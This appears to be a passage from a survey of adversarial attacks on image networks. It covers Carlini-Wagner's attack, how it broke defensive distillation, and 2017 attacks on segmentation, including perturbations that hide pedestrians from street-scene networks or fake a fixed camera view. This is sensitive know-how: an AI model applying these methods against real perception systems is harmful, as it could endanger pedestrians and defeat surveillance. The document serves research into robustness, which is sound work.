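At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even: logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but about 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 at T = 100. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the labelled images at a high temperature, such as 100.
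2. Run this network on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network with the same architecture, at the same temperature, using these probabilities as the labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues reasoned that ordinary labels train a network to assign full probability to one class, even when a digit is ambiguous. They hoped that training on probabilities instead, which indicate how classes resemble each other, would make the network's output change more smoothly around each image.

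They tested the defence with their own group's L0 attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. In each round, the attack uses gradients to estimate which pixels would most raise the target class's score and lower the others, then sets those pixels to a fixed high value. It stops when the network outputs the target class or when the attack has changed 112 values, or one in seven pixels of an MNIST digit. They tried to get 100 images from each dataset misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, making 900 attempts per network.

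On MNIST the attack succeeded in 95.89% of attempts against the ordinary network and in 0.45% against a network distilled at T = 100. On CIFAR-10 the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. The defence changed accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then reported a similar result for FGSM in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. Its success rate on MNIST with ε = 0.3 fell from 88% to under 1.5%.

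Papernot and colleagues explained the result by the size of the gradients. At temperature T, the rate at which the probability of class i changes with pixel j is

∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T)·yᵢ·(∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − Σₗ yₗ·∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

For fixed logits, a higher T makes this rate smaller. But the finished network runs at T = 1, so the factor 1/T no longer reduces the rate. They suggested that training had built the low sensitivity into the weights and acknowledged that this needed further analysis.

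Their measurements seemed to support their argument. Without distillation, the average size of the gradient was above 0.001 for 4,763 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. With distillation at T = 100, it was above 0.001 for only 172 images and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908. They concluded that the network had become smoother, and doubted that knowing about the defence would help an attacker much.

### Distance plus a penalty

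Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted an attack strong enough that its failure would mean something. Carlini and Wagner took the minimum-distance form of the problem and, like Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

In the 2013 attack, c multiplied the distance. Here it multiplies the penalty, so a larger c pushes harder towards the target label. The function f has to be at most zero exactly when the network outputs the target t. Their choice compares logits:

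f(x′) = max(max{zᵢ : i ≠ t} − zₜ, −κ)

The inner part is the highest non-target logit minus the target logit. If the logits are (5, 3, 1) and the third class is the target, f is 5 − 1 = 4. The attack can reduce f by lowering the first logit or raising the third. The second logit does not affect f unless it becomes the highest non-target logit.

Suppose the attack reaches (3.5, 2, 3.7). The target now leads by 0.2, so the margin is −0.2. If κ is 0, f is already at its minimum of 0, and the optimiser only makes δ smaller. If κ is 5, f is −0.2 and can still fall to −5, so minimising it pushes the target's lead towards 5, where the target is about 148 times as probable as the runner-up. κ therefore sets how confidently the network should misclassify the image, and a higher κ generally needs a larger change.

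The pixels also have to stay between 0 and 1. Resetting stray values after every step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Putting the limits inside f instead creates flat regions: once a value has gone well past 1, its gradient is zero and the optimiser has no reason to bring it back. To avoid both problems, Carlini and Wagner gave each pixel a new variable w, which can take any value, and set

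xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, and a w of 3 gives 0.9975. The optimiser can then search over w without limits. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each variable, because it found equally good solutions faster than the other two methods they tried.

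The attack chooses c by binary search, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success until it settles near the smallest value that works. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while with c above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. The smallest working c gave a distance from the original image within 5% of the best in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. Gradient descent can still get stuck in a local minimum, so the attack can also start from several random points near the original image.

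The last step is to round each pixel value to one of the 256 values that an ordinary image file can store, which can undo a very small perturbation. Carlini and Wagner rounded every result, and when rounding made an attack fail, they changed one pixel value at a time until it worked again. This repair always succeeded. They counted an attack as successful only if the image still fooled the network after rounding.

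### Why the penalty matters

They compared seven candidates for f on 1,000 random MNIST cases. Each run used 20 rounds of search for c, with 10,000 optimisation steps per round. These are the results for random targets with the tanh variables:

| What f is based on | Success rate | Mean L2 distance when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| Margin between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 |
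| Smoothed margin between probabilities | 44% | 3.47 |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Margin between logits | 100% | 3.47 |
| Smoothed margin between logits | 100% | 3.53 |

The smallest mean distance, 3.22, belongs to a function that failed more than half the time. It averages only the successes, which were probably the easier cases. With the hardest target for each image, the same function had an even lower mean of 2.93 but succeeded only 18% of the time, while the logit margin succeeded every time with a mean of 6.03. Among the functions that never failed, the logit margin did best, and cross-entropy needed about 25% more distance. (The distances are useful only for comparison within the table. Carlini and Wagner's later MNIST figures for the finished attack are about half as large, perhaps because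 these are squared.)

The logit margin works better because the target's softmax probability barely changes while its logit is far below the largest one. With logits of (5, 3, 1), raising the target's logit from 1 to 2 cuts the margin from 4 to 3 but raises its probability only from 0.016 to 0.042. Raising the same logit from 4 to 5 cuts the margin by the same amount but raises the probability from 0.24 to 0.47. An attack that follows the probability therefore gets little guidance at the start.

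To see whether real networks behave this way, Carlini and Wagner measured the target class's logit along the straight line from each of 1,000 MNIST and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to its adversarial example. The logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore followed an S-shaped curve, almost flat near the original image and steep further on. The logit's near-linear change also fits the linear explanation of 2014, although they tested only the lines that led to adversarial examples.

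No single value of c works well if f is almost flat near the original image. The optimiser leaves the original image only if c·f falls by more than the distance grows, so c must be larger than 1 divided by the size of f's gradient. For the function they call cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large by the end, where the optimiser reduces f quickly and the distance has almost no influence. The function based on the shortfall from 0.5 had the same problem, and the average c that worked for it was about a million. The logit margin falls at a fairly steady rate, so one value of c suits the whole path.

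This explanation is convincing for the shortfall function, which uses the probability directly, but less convincing for cross-entropy, because the logarithm of a tiny probability still changes quickly when the logit does. The published formulas for cross-entropy and for the other logarithmic function also look like misprints (one takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive), so it isn't clear what the experiment minimised. The advantage of the logit margin doesn't depend on this explanation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) lists the margin, under the name "difference of logits", among the three losses that most gradient-based attacks now use.

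### Few pixels, or a small change to each

The L0 distance has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner ran their L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, they estimated how much each pixel had contributed to lowering f by multiplying the pixel's change by its gradient. They restored the original value of the pixel that had contributed least, kept it fixed, and ran the attack again on the rest. They stopped when the L2 attack could no longer succeed with the remaining pixels. Papernot's attack instead starts with no changed pixels and adds more. Choosing the pixel with the smallest change, without considering its gradient, is simpler but resulted in 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

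The L∞ distance depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero for all smaller changes. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The distance penalises only the first, so the optimiser reduces that one and may let the second grow to 0.51. It can then alternate between the two without making progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold τ by the excess. With τ = 0.45, the two pixels contribute 0.05 and 0.04 to the penalty, and the optimiser reduces both. The threshold starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below it, the attack multiplies it by 0.9 and runs again, stopping when it can no longer get every change under the threshold.

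### Against the earlier attacks

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with earlier ones on 1,000 images from each dataset. For FGSM and the iterated version they searched for the smallest ε that produced the target. The table gives the success rate for random targets, followed by the mean distance over the successes:

| Distance | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini-Wagner | 100%, 16 | 100%, 13 | 100%, 410 |
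| L0 | Papernot's, using logits | 100%, 56 | 100%, 58 | 0% |
| L2 | Carlini-Wagner | 100%, 1.76 | 100%, 0.33 | 100%, 0.96 |
| L∞ | Carlini-Wagner | 100%, 0.16 | 100%, 0.013 | 100%, 0.006 |
| L∞ | Iterated gradient sign | 100%, 0.19 | 100%, 0.014 | 99%, 0.01 |
| L∞ | FGSM | 42%, 0.26 | 51%, 0.029 | 2%, 0.064 |

FGSM hardly ever reached a chosen label among ImageNet's thousand classes, whatever the value of ε. Papernot's attack needed too much computation to run on ImageNet, because it compares every pair of pixel values at each step. An Inception image has about 268,000 values, which gives some 2³⁶ pairs. Carlini and Wagner therefore counted the attack as failing on every image.

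DeepFool was the best earlier L2 attack. It treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. Because it is untargeted, it is fairest to compare it with the Carlini-Wagner attack on the easiest target. The mean L2 distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.17 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.85 for DeepFool, and on ImageNet it was 0.32 and 0.91.

Carlini and Wagner's attack had a much smaller advantage under L∞. Iterated gradient sign succeeded almost as often, and its changes were only slightly larger on the two small datasets. For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, it found smaller changes, with a mean of about 0.008 compared with 0.009. Most of the improvement over FGSM under L∞ therefore came from taking many steps rather than from the new penalty.

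Carlini and Wagner also claim that on ImageNet they could produce any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of 1/255, or about 0.004. That matches the mean change they report for the easiest targets. The mean was 0.006 for random targets and 0.01 for the least likely class, so many targets must have needed more than one brightness step. Even those changes were far too small for most people to notice.

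Carlini and Wagner's L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than iterated gradient sign, though none of their attacks took more than a few minutes per image. Cinà and colleagues point out that comparisons like this favour whichever attack does the most computation, and their own benchmark gives every attack the same maximum number of queries to the network. The running time is a problem for a defender who wants to run the attack inside a training loop, but not for an attacker with one image to alter.

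### Why distillation had seemed to work

The argument for distillation depended on the logits staying fixed, but training changes them. During training, the softmax takes z/T, the logits divided by the temperature, as its input. To give the right class a probability near 1 at T = 100, the network has to produce logits about 100 times larger than usual. When the temperature is set back to 1, these large logits go into the softmax without being scaled down.

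Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that on MNIST the L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

If the logits (5, 3, 1) become (500, 300, 100), the second class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷ and the third about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. Networks normally use 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent anything smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore stores the probabilities as exactly 1, 0 and 0, and the gradient computed through them is also exactly zero. An attack that relies on this gradient stops before changing anything, even if an adversarial example is very close. Papernot and colleagues had also used 32-bit numbers, and most of their CIFAR-10 gradients were below 10⁻⁴⁰. This was a sign that the numbers were too small for the computer to handle,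 but they thought it meant the network was smoother.

The remedy is to divide the logits by T again before computing the gradient. This leaves the label unchanged, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest. With this correction and two smaller ones, Papernot's attack reached its target on 96.4% of images from the distilled MNIST network, changing about 36 pixels on average. The same modified attack succeeded on 86% of images from an ordinary network, changing about 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner caution that this doesn't show that distillation weakens a network, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

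Other attacks had failed for similar reasons. The 2013 attack of Szegedy and colleagues stopped immediately on a distilled network but worked again when Carlini and Wagner replaced its loss with the logit margin. The version of Papernot's attack that uses logits avoided vanishing gradients, but it failed because it gives equal weight to every change in a logit, including changes to classes that could not become the top prediction. Larger logits made that flaw worse. FGSM was an exception. It still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they say they don't know why.

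Their own attacks use the logits and needed no correction. Against networks distilled at T = 100, all three versions succeeded on every image. These are the mean distances for random targets:

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

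Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no protection. On MNIST, it increased the distance between original and adversarial images by about 12% to 25%. On CIFAR-10, the L2 and L∞ distances rose by about 80%, a larger increase than their conclusion suggests, but an L∞ change of 0.023 is still only about six steps on the 0–255 pixel scale.

The temperature, which was supposed to control the level of protection, made no difference to the L2 attack. Carlini and Wagner trained networks on MNIST at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found a correlation of −0.05 between temperature and the mean distance to an adversarial example. When they ran Papernot's attack across the same temperatures, its success rate fell steeply, as the defenders had reported. The original measurements were therefore sound, but they showed only that one attack worked poorly on large logits.

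*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes defensive distillation as gradient masking, a defence that hides useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. According to the same survey, Papernot's group later extended the method in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) to deal with its numerical instabilities.

### Attacking through another network

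An attacker can also avoid the distilled network's gradients by making adversarial examples on an ordinary network and relying on them to transfer. An example that only just crosses the boundary between two classes in one network may not cross it in another, where the boundary is slightly different. Carlini and Wagner expected examples with a higher κ to transfer more often, since the first network misclassifies them by a wider margin.

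Carlini and Wagner first trained two ordinary networks, each on half of the MNIST training data, then made adversarial examples on one and tried them on the other. The transfer rate rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20 and then levelled off near 100%. At κ = 20, the first network assigns the target class a probability nearly 500 million times that of any other class.

They then replaced the second network with one distilled at T = 100. The adversarial examples still transferred, although the transfer rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. Distillation made transfer somewhat harder, but an attacker could compensate by generating higher-confidence examples, which required larger changes to the image.

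Carlini and Wagner recommend testing any new defence with adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary network, as well as attacking it directly with their L2 method. The transfer test needs no gradients from the defended network, so it can reveal weaknesses in a defence that blocks gradients completely. Passing the test would not prove a network robust, because the defence may still be vulnerable to examples made specifically against it.

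## 2017: attacks on semantic segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so an attacker has far more outputs to change than when attacking a classifier. Much of the early work used Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes photographed from cars, with 19 classes such as road, car and person. Researchers often shrank the images to 1024 × 512 pixels to save memory, which still left 524,288 labels per image. The attacker has to change these labels with a single perturbation and has only three input values per label, whereas a classifier of 224 × 224 photographs has 150,528 input values for a single label.

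The attack is easier than it looks from these numbers, because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object and tend to change label together. Four studies from 2017 found that small perturbations could change almost any part of the label map.

### Many decisions in one loss

A segmentation network trains on a classifier's loss summed over all the pixels. An attacker can apply FGSM and its iterated versions to this sum with no other change, either increasing it for the correct label map or decreasing it for a label map the attacker chooses.

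Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, point out that an attacker cannot choose the perturbation for each output pixel separately, because the receptive fields of different output pixels (the patches of input that affect them) largely overlap. The gradients for two pixels may even point in opposite directions.

Cross-entropy makes this conflict worse because it keeps falling as the probability of the target label rises, so pixels that already have that label still influence the gradient. If the target label has probability p at some pixel, the loss there falls at a rate of 1 − p as the target's logit rises. A thousand pixels at p = 0.9 have a combined rate of 100, while fifty pixels at p = 0.02 have a combined rate of 49. If the two groups need opposite changes to the input, the attack raises p further at the thousand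 pixels that already have the target label and leaves the other fifty wrong. To prevent this, Metzen and colleagues set a pixel's loss to zero once its target label has a probability above 0.75.

The usual measures can also hide the effect of an attack. If an image has 12 pixels of road and 4 of pedestrian, and an attack makes the network label all 16 as road, pixel accuracy is still 75% and mean IoU is 0.375, as with the network that overlooked the dog in the earlier example. But the IoU for pedestrians is 0, and as an attack on a car's emergency braking system, it has succeeded completely. With more classes, such an attack barely changes even mean IoU. If a network has an IoU of 0.6 for pedestrians, missing every pedestrian lowers the mean over 19 classes by only about 0.03. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) notes that the fooling rate is well defined for classifiers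 but not for segmentation.

Researchers who wanted to hide one class therefore reported the percentage of that class's pixels that changed label and the percentage of other pixels that kept theirs. In the 16-pixel example, both are 100%. None of these measures has a useful gradient, so the four studies attacked pixel scores or losses. Houdini, a 2017 attack also used on speech, instead approximates the measure itself.

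### Removing people from a street scene

A targeted attack on a segmentation network needs a target label for every pixel, and an arbitrary map would look wrong to anyone monitoring the output. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Fischer, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack meant to remove people from the predicted maps of Cityscapes images while leaving the rest of each map unchanged.

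The target map kept the network's own prediction for the unaltered image, except that each pixel labelled "person" took the label of the nearest pixel that was not a person. Someone standing on a pavement in front of a building would be relabelled as pavement around the feet and building higher up. An attacker can construct this map without knowing the true labels.

Fischer and colleagues attacked FCN-8s, a fully convolutional network built on the VGG16 image classifier. The network had a mean IoU of 55.5%. They used the iterated attack of Kurakin and colleagues, but their target was the new map instead of the least likely class, and they took about 12 steps for an ε of 10. At an ε of about 10, the attack hid over 85% of the person pixels and preserved over 97% of the others.

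Fischer and colleagues also tried keeping only the part of the finished perturbation that lay on the people. At small ε this hid fewer person pixels than the full perturbation did, but the difference shrank at larger ε, and the background stayed intact. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the noise on the people. They didn't recompute the perturbation for the smaller area, so an attack designed for it could probably do better.

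### One perturbation for every image

That attack needs a new optimisation for each image, which is a problem for an attacker who doesn't know in advance what a camera will see. A universal perturbation avoids this, because the attacker computes it once and adds it to any image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, introduced the idea for classifiers. They looked for a single δ within a bound ε such that C(x + δ) differs from C(x) for at least a chosen share of natural images x. Their algorithm works through a set of training images:

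1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Take the next image and add δ. If the label has already changed, go on to another image.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest further change that takes the image across a class boundary, and add this change to δ.
4. If δ is now larger than ε, replace it with the nearest perturbation inside the limit.
5. After each pass through the images, measure how many labels δ changes. Stop if the share is high enough, or make another pass.

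They computed the perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, and tested it on 50,000 other images. With an L∞ limit of 10 brightness levels, it changed 77.8% to 93.7% of the labels, depending on which of six networks they attacked. A perturbation computed for GoogLeNet from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed over 30% of the labels. A perturbation computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels on each of the other five networks.

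To explain this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many images, which is perpendicular to the class boundary near the image. Most of these perturbations lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images. If the boundaries around different images had unrelated orientations, the perturbations would spread over the whole space, and no single one could do much better than noise. On the CaffeNet network, random noise with an L2 length of 2,000 changed 10% of the labels. A random perturbation of the same length, chosen from the 100 main directions, changed 38%, and the universal perturbation changed about 85%.

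In a linear model with two classes, all these directions are the same, which is why one pattern worked on every 3 in the 2014 logistic regression experiment. The shared subspace looks like a weaker version of this effect. However, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes later theoretical work that complicates this interpretation by linking universal perturbations to shared directions in which the boundaries are highly curved.

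Training on universal perturbations helped only a little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the VGG-F network for five more rounds on a mixture of clean and altered images, then computed a new perturbation against it. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. Repeating the whole procedure gave a rate of 80.0%.

### A fixed scene, or a street without pedestrians

Metzen and colleagues applied universal perturbations to segmentation and made them targeted. They had not been sure that such perturbations would exist, because the receptive fields overlap. They attacked an FCN-8s network with a mean IoU of 64.8% on Cityscapes, running the iterated attack for 60 steps and averaging the loss gradient over the training images.

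In one experiment, the target for every image was the same street scene, an arbitrary label map from the dataset. An attacker might use this against a fixed surveillance camera, so that its output continued to show an empty shop during a robbery. The other experiment removed pedestrians, using the nearest-neighbour maps described above. These are the results on 500 images that played no part in computing the perturbations:

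| ε | Pixels matching the fixed scene | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Other pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

The percentages for the fixed scene somewhat overstate the attack's effect. Most pictures taken from a car have road at the bottom and buildings on both sides, so any two label maps will agree in many places without an attack. Metzen and colleagues give no baseline figure for ε = 0, and much of the 60.9% at ε = 2 may come from this overlap. Overlap is a much less plausible explanation for the 91.0% at ε = 10, a level of noise visible only on closer inspection.

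The perturbation for the fixed scene has visible horizontal and vertical edges where the target has buildings and fences. When the network was given only the perturbation, its output strongly resembled the target scene. Classifiers also seem to respond more to the faint perturbation than to the image it is added to. According to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, the logits for an image with a universal perturbation correlate strongly with those for the perturbation alone and only weakly with those for the clean image.

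Pedestrians occupy few pixels, so hiding them required a change to the loss. With every pixel weighted equally, the attack preserved 96% of the background but hid only 41% of the pedestrian pixels. Metzen and colleagues therefore gave the pedestrian pixels a weight of 0.9999 and the rest 0.0001. The attack then hid 92% of the pedestrian pixels but preserved only 86% of the background. In an image of this size, that leaves some 70,000 background pixels with the wrong label, and Metzen and colleagues concede that the patchy result would probably make a person suspicious. Perturbations computed separately for each image hid the pedestrians and preserved the background almost perfectly.

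The universal perturbation also overfitted its training images. At ε = 10 it hid all the pedestrian pixels in those images, compared with 92% in new ones. To limit overfitting, Metzen and colleagues computed a square of 512 × 512 pixels and repeated it across the image, which halved the number of values to choose. Smaller squares hid more pedestrians in new images but damaged the background more.

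On CamVid, another set of street scenes, the same perturbations hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and made the output match the fixed scene at 78% of pixels. On another network, PSPNet, the fixed-scene perturbation caused errors but did not produce the target scene. The output's IoU with the true labels fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, while its IoU with the target scene was only 9.5%.

Attackers don't need to know what typical images look like either. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) reports that GD-UAP, which computes universal perturbations without training images, also works against segmentation. But all these attacks require control over the exact pixel values that reach the network, and Metzen and colleagues left attacks on physical scenes for later work.

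### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, tried to make every pixel wrong at once. Their attack, Dense Adversary Generation or DAG, treats each pixel as a separate target with a correct class lₙ. Write fₖ(x, n) for the logit of class k at pixel n. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Give every pixel a wrong label l′ₙ. DAG draws a random reshuffling of the classes for each image, with no class left in place, so that all the dog pixels in one image might get the label "train".
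2. Run the network on the current image xₘ and list the pixels that it still labels correctly.
3. For each pixel on this list, compute the gradient of the wrong class's logit minus that of the correct class, and add the results:
 rₘ = Σₙ [∇f_l′ₙ(xₘ, n) − ∇f_lₙ(xₘ, n)]
4. Rescale the sum so that its largest entry is 0.5 brightness levels: r′ₘ = 0.5·rₘ / ‖rₘ‖∞.
5. Add r′ₘ to the image.
6. Stop if the network no longer labels any pixel correctly, or after 200 steps. Otherwise return to step 2.

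The perturbation is the sum of all the r′ₘ, and a final operation resets any pixel value outside 0–255. Like the Carlini-Wagner attack, DAG compares logits instead of probabilities. It stops attacking a pixel as soon as the pixel's label is wrong, even if the new label isn't the one chosen in step 1, and resumes if a later step makes the label correct again. The chosen label therefore mainly gives the attack a direction. Ignoring pixels that are already wrong also deals with the conflict between pixels more bluntly than the 0.75 threshold of Metzen and colleagues, since those pixels have no influence on the next step.

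DAG has no fixed ε. 200 steps could move a value by 100 brightness levels, but the attack needed an average of only 32 steps for a network based on AlexNet and 54 for one based on VGG16. DAG also doesn't take the sign of the gradient, so most values move by much less than 0.5 in each step. The root-mean-square change per pixel was 0.0025 to 0.0030 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one brightness level.

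DAG lowered the mean IoU of the VGG16 network from 65.49% to 4.09% on 736 images from PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes and background. The remaining 4% probably comes from the background pixels, which Xie and colleagues didn't attack, for simplicity. A network that got every object wrong but had a background IoU of 86% would have a mean IoU of 4.1% over the 21 classes. When the rows and columns of the perturbation were shuffled, the mean IoU was 65.47%, so the effect comes from the pattern of the noise and not from its amount.

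They then tested each perturbation on other networks. The table gives mean IoU in per cent. The "retrained" network has the same architecture as the VGG16 network but a slightly different training set, and DeepLab is a newer segmentation system, in versions based on VGG16 and on ResNet-101:

| Perturbation made on | AlexNet | VGG16 | VGG16, retrained | DeepLab, VGG16 | DeepLab, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
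| None | 48.04 | 65.49 | 67.09 | 70.72 | 76.11 |
| AlexNet | 3.98 | 64.82 | 66.54 | 70.18 | 75.45 |
| VGG16 | 46.21 | 4.09 | 16.36 | 45.16 | 73.98 |
| Sum of both | 4.83 | 4.23 | 17.59 | 43.95 | 73.26 |

The perturbations transferred well only between networks built on the same classifier. Between networks built on different classifiers, they lowered mean IoU by about two points at most. This is much less transfer than Goodfellow and colleagues found between MNIST classifiers in 2014, and the linear explanation doesn't obviously predict the difference. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) cites later experiments by Gu and colleagues that also found less transfer between segmentation networks than between classifiers. The kind of attack may be part of the reason, because examples made in many small steps also transferred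 less often between classifiers.

DAG also works against object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. A detector first proposes candidate boxes and then classifies them, so the attack treats each box as a target. However, altering the image changes the proposals, and the detector may still classify the new boxes correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore kept about 3,000 overlapping candidates per image instead of 300, so that any new box would be close to one they had attacked. The attack reduced a VGG16 detector's mean average precision, which reflects both missed objects and false boxes, from 69.14% to 5.92%.

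Perturbations even transferred between detection and segmentation if the networks shared an architecture, so the underlying classifier evidently mattered more than the task. On a different set of images, perturbations made on the VGG16 detector lowered the VGG16 segmentation network's score from 54.87% to 43.06%, and those made on the segmentation network lowered the detector's score from 68.88% to 56.33%.

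An attacker who doesn't know a network's architecture can add together perturbations computed for several other networks. In a test on only 110 images, the sum of four perturbations, two from detectors and two from segmentation networks, lowered the score of a ResNet-101 detector that was not among the four from 80.20% to 64.52%. The best single perturbation lowered it to 73.86%, but the sum was also a larger change to the image, with a root-mean-square size of 0.0040.

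### Did some architectures resist?

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, compared eight architectures on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes, with values of ε from 0.25 to 32. They used FGSM and an iterated version, each both untargeted and aimed at the least likely class for each pixel. These are some of their mean IoU figures on VOC, in per cent, with ε = 8:

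| Network | Unaltered images | FGSM | Iterated, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-8s, VGG16 | 68.7 | 19.9 | 10.4 |
| FCN-8s, ResNet-101 | 68.8 | 32.0 | 18.2 |
| DeepLab v2, VGG16 | 66.9 | 13.9 | 6.7 |
| DeepLab v2, ResNet-101 | 73.3 | 27.7 | 11.3 |
| DeepLab v2, ResNet-101, three scales | 73.9 | 39.2 | 15.5 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 75.9 | 29.2 | 11.1 |

Networks based on ResNet were more robust than those based on VGG16. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its output to its input, so information can bypass the block. VGG16 has no such connections. Arnab and colleagues could not explain why they would help. Network size affected robustness less than work on classifiers had suggested. E-Net, a 1.5-megabyte network that also uses these connections, was often about as robust on Cityscapes as a VGG-based network 341 times larger.

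They recommended the three-scale DeepLab for safety-critical uses. It clearly performed best under FGSM, but under the iterated attack at ε = 8 the ResNet version of FCN-8s kept a higher IoU, and neither network remained usable. Even FGSM with ε = 0.25 lowered every network's IoU by at least 9% of its original value, although rounding the pixel values to save an ordinary image file would usually erase such a small change.

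Some results suggest that the attacks were too weak to measure robustness. On Cityscapes with ε = 32, PSPNet had a mean IoU of 1.9% after one FGSM step but 4.3% after the untargeted iterated attack. The iterated attack can reach any point that FGSM can, so its higher IoU means that it missed more damaging changes. Arnab and colleagues thought the dataset might make networks unusually sensitive to single-step attacks. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) and *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) later used stronger attacks and found that earlier tests had greatly overestimated the robustness of segmentation networks.

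### Several scales at once

The three-scale DeepLab processes an image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and takes the most confident prediction for each pixel. Perturbations transfer poorly between these scales. When the iterated attack with ε = 8 targeted the full-size branch, that branch kept 15.5% of its original IoU, while the 75% branch kept 89.9%, the 50% branch 96.9% and the combined network 91.9%.

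An attacker who knows about the scales can compute the gradient through all three. Under this attack, the combined network kept 21.5% of its IoU, only six points more than the full-size branch under its own attack. The difference was larger under FGSM, where the combined network kept 53.1% and the full-size branch 37.7%. Part of this difference may be due to gradient masking, because the gradient at each pixel passes only through the scale that gave the most confident prediction. A test on FCN-8s also suggests masking. FGSM examples made at the 75% scale alone left a three-scale version with 42.8% of its IoU, while those made with the three-scale network's own gradient left it with 47.8%.

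Other changes to the input also seemed to protect the network until the attack took them into account. With ε = 8, the iterated attack lowered the three-scale DeepLab's mean IoU to 15.5%. When Arnab and colleagues compressed the altered image as a JPEG of random quality before the network received it, mean IoU was 47.7%, and with random blurring it was 43.5%. They then changed the attack to average the gradient over ten random versions of the transformation at each step. JPEG compression has no usable gradient, so the attack computed the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged. Mean IoU fell to 19.7% with JPEG compression and 18.4% with blurring.

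### Smoothing the label map

Many segmentation systems of the time ended with a conditional random field, or CRF, which encourages pixels that are close together or similar in colour to take the same label. Adversarial perturbations look like fine-grained noise, so this smoothing seemed a plausible way to remove their effects. CRF-RNN, which is FCN-8s with a CRF as its last layer, resisted untargeted attacks noticeably better than FCN-8s alone.

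When Arnab and colleagues increased CRF-RNN's smoothing, the network did not become more robust. Robustness rose with the network's confidence. The average probability of the predicted class was 99.1% for CRF-RNN and 95.2% for FCN-8s. A confident correct prediction has a small loss and a small gradient, and defensive distillation had also blocked attacks by shrinking gradients. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so shrinking the whole gradient equally would make no difference. But confidence varies between pixels, and the most confident ones contribute least to the summed gradient, so FGSM's single step probably targets pixels that were already uncertain.

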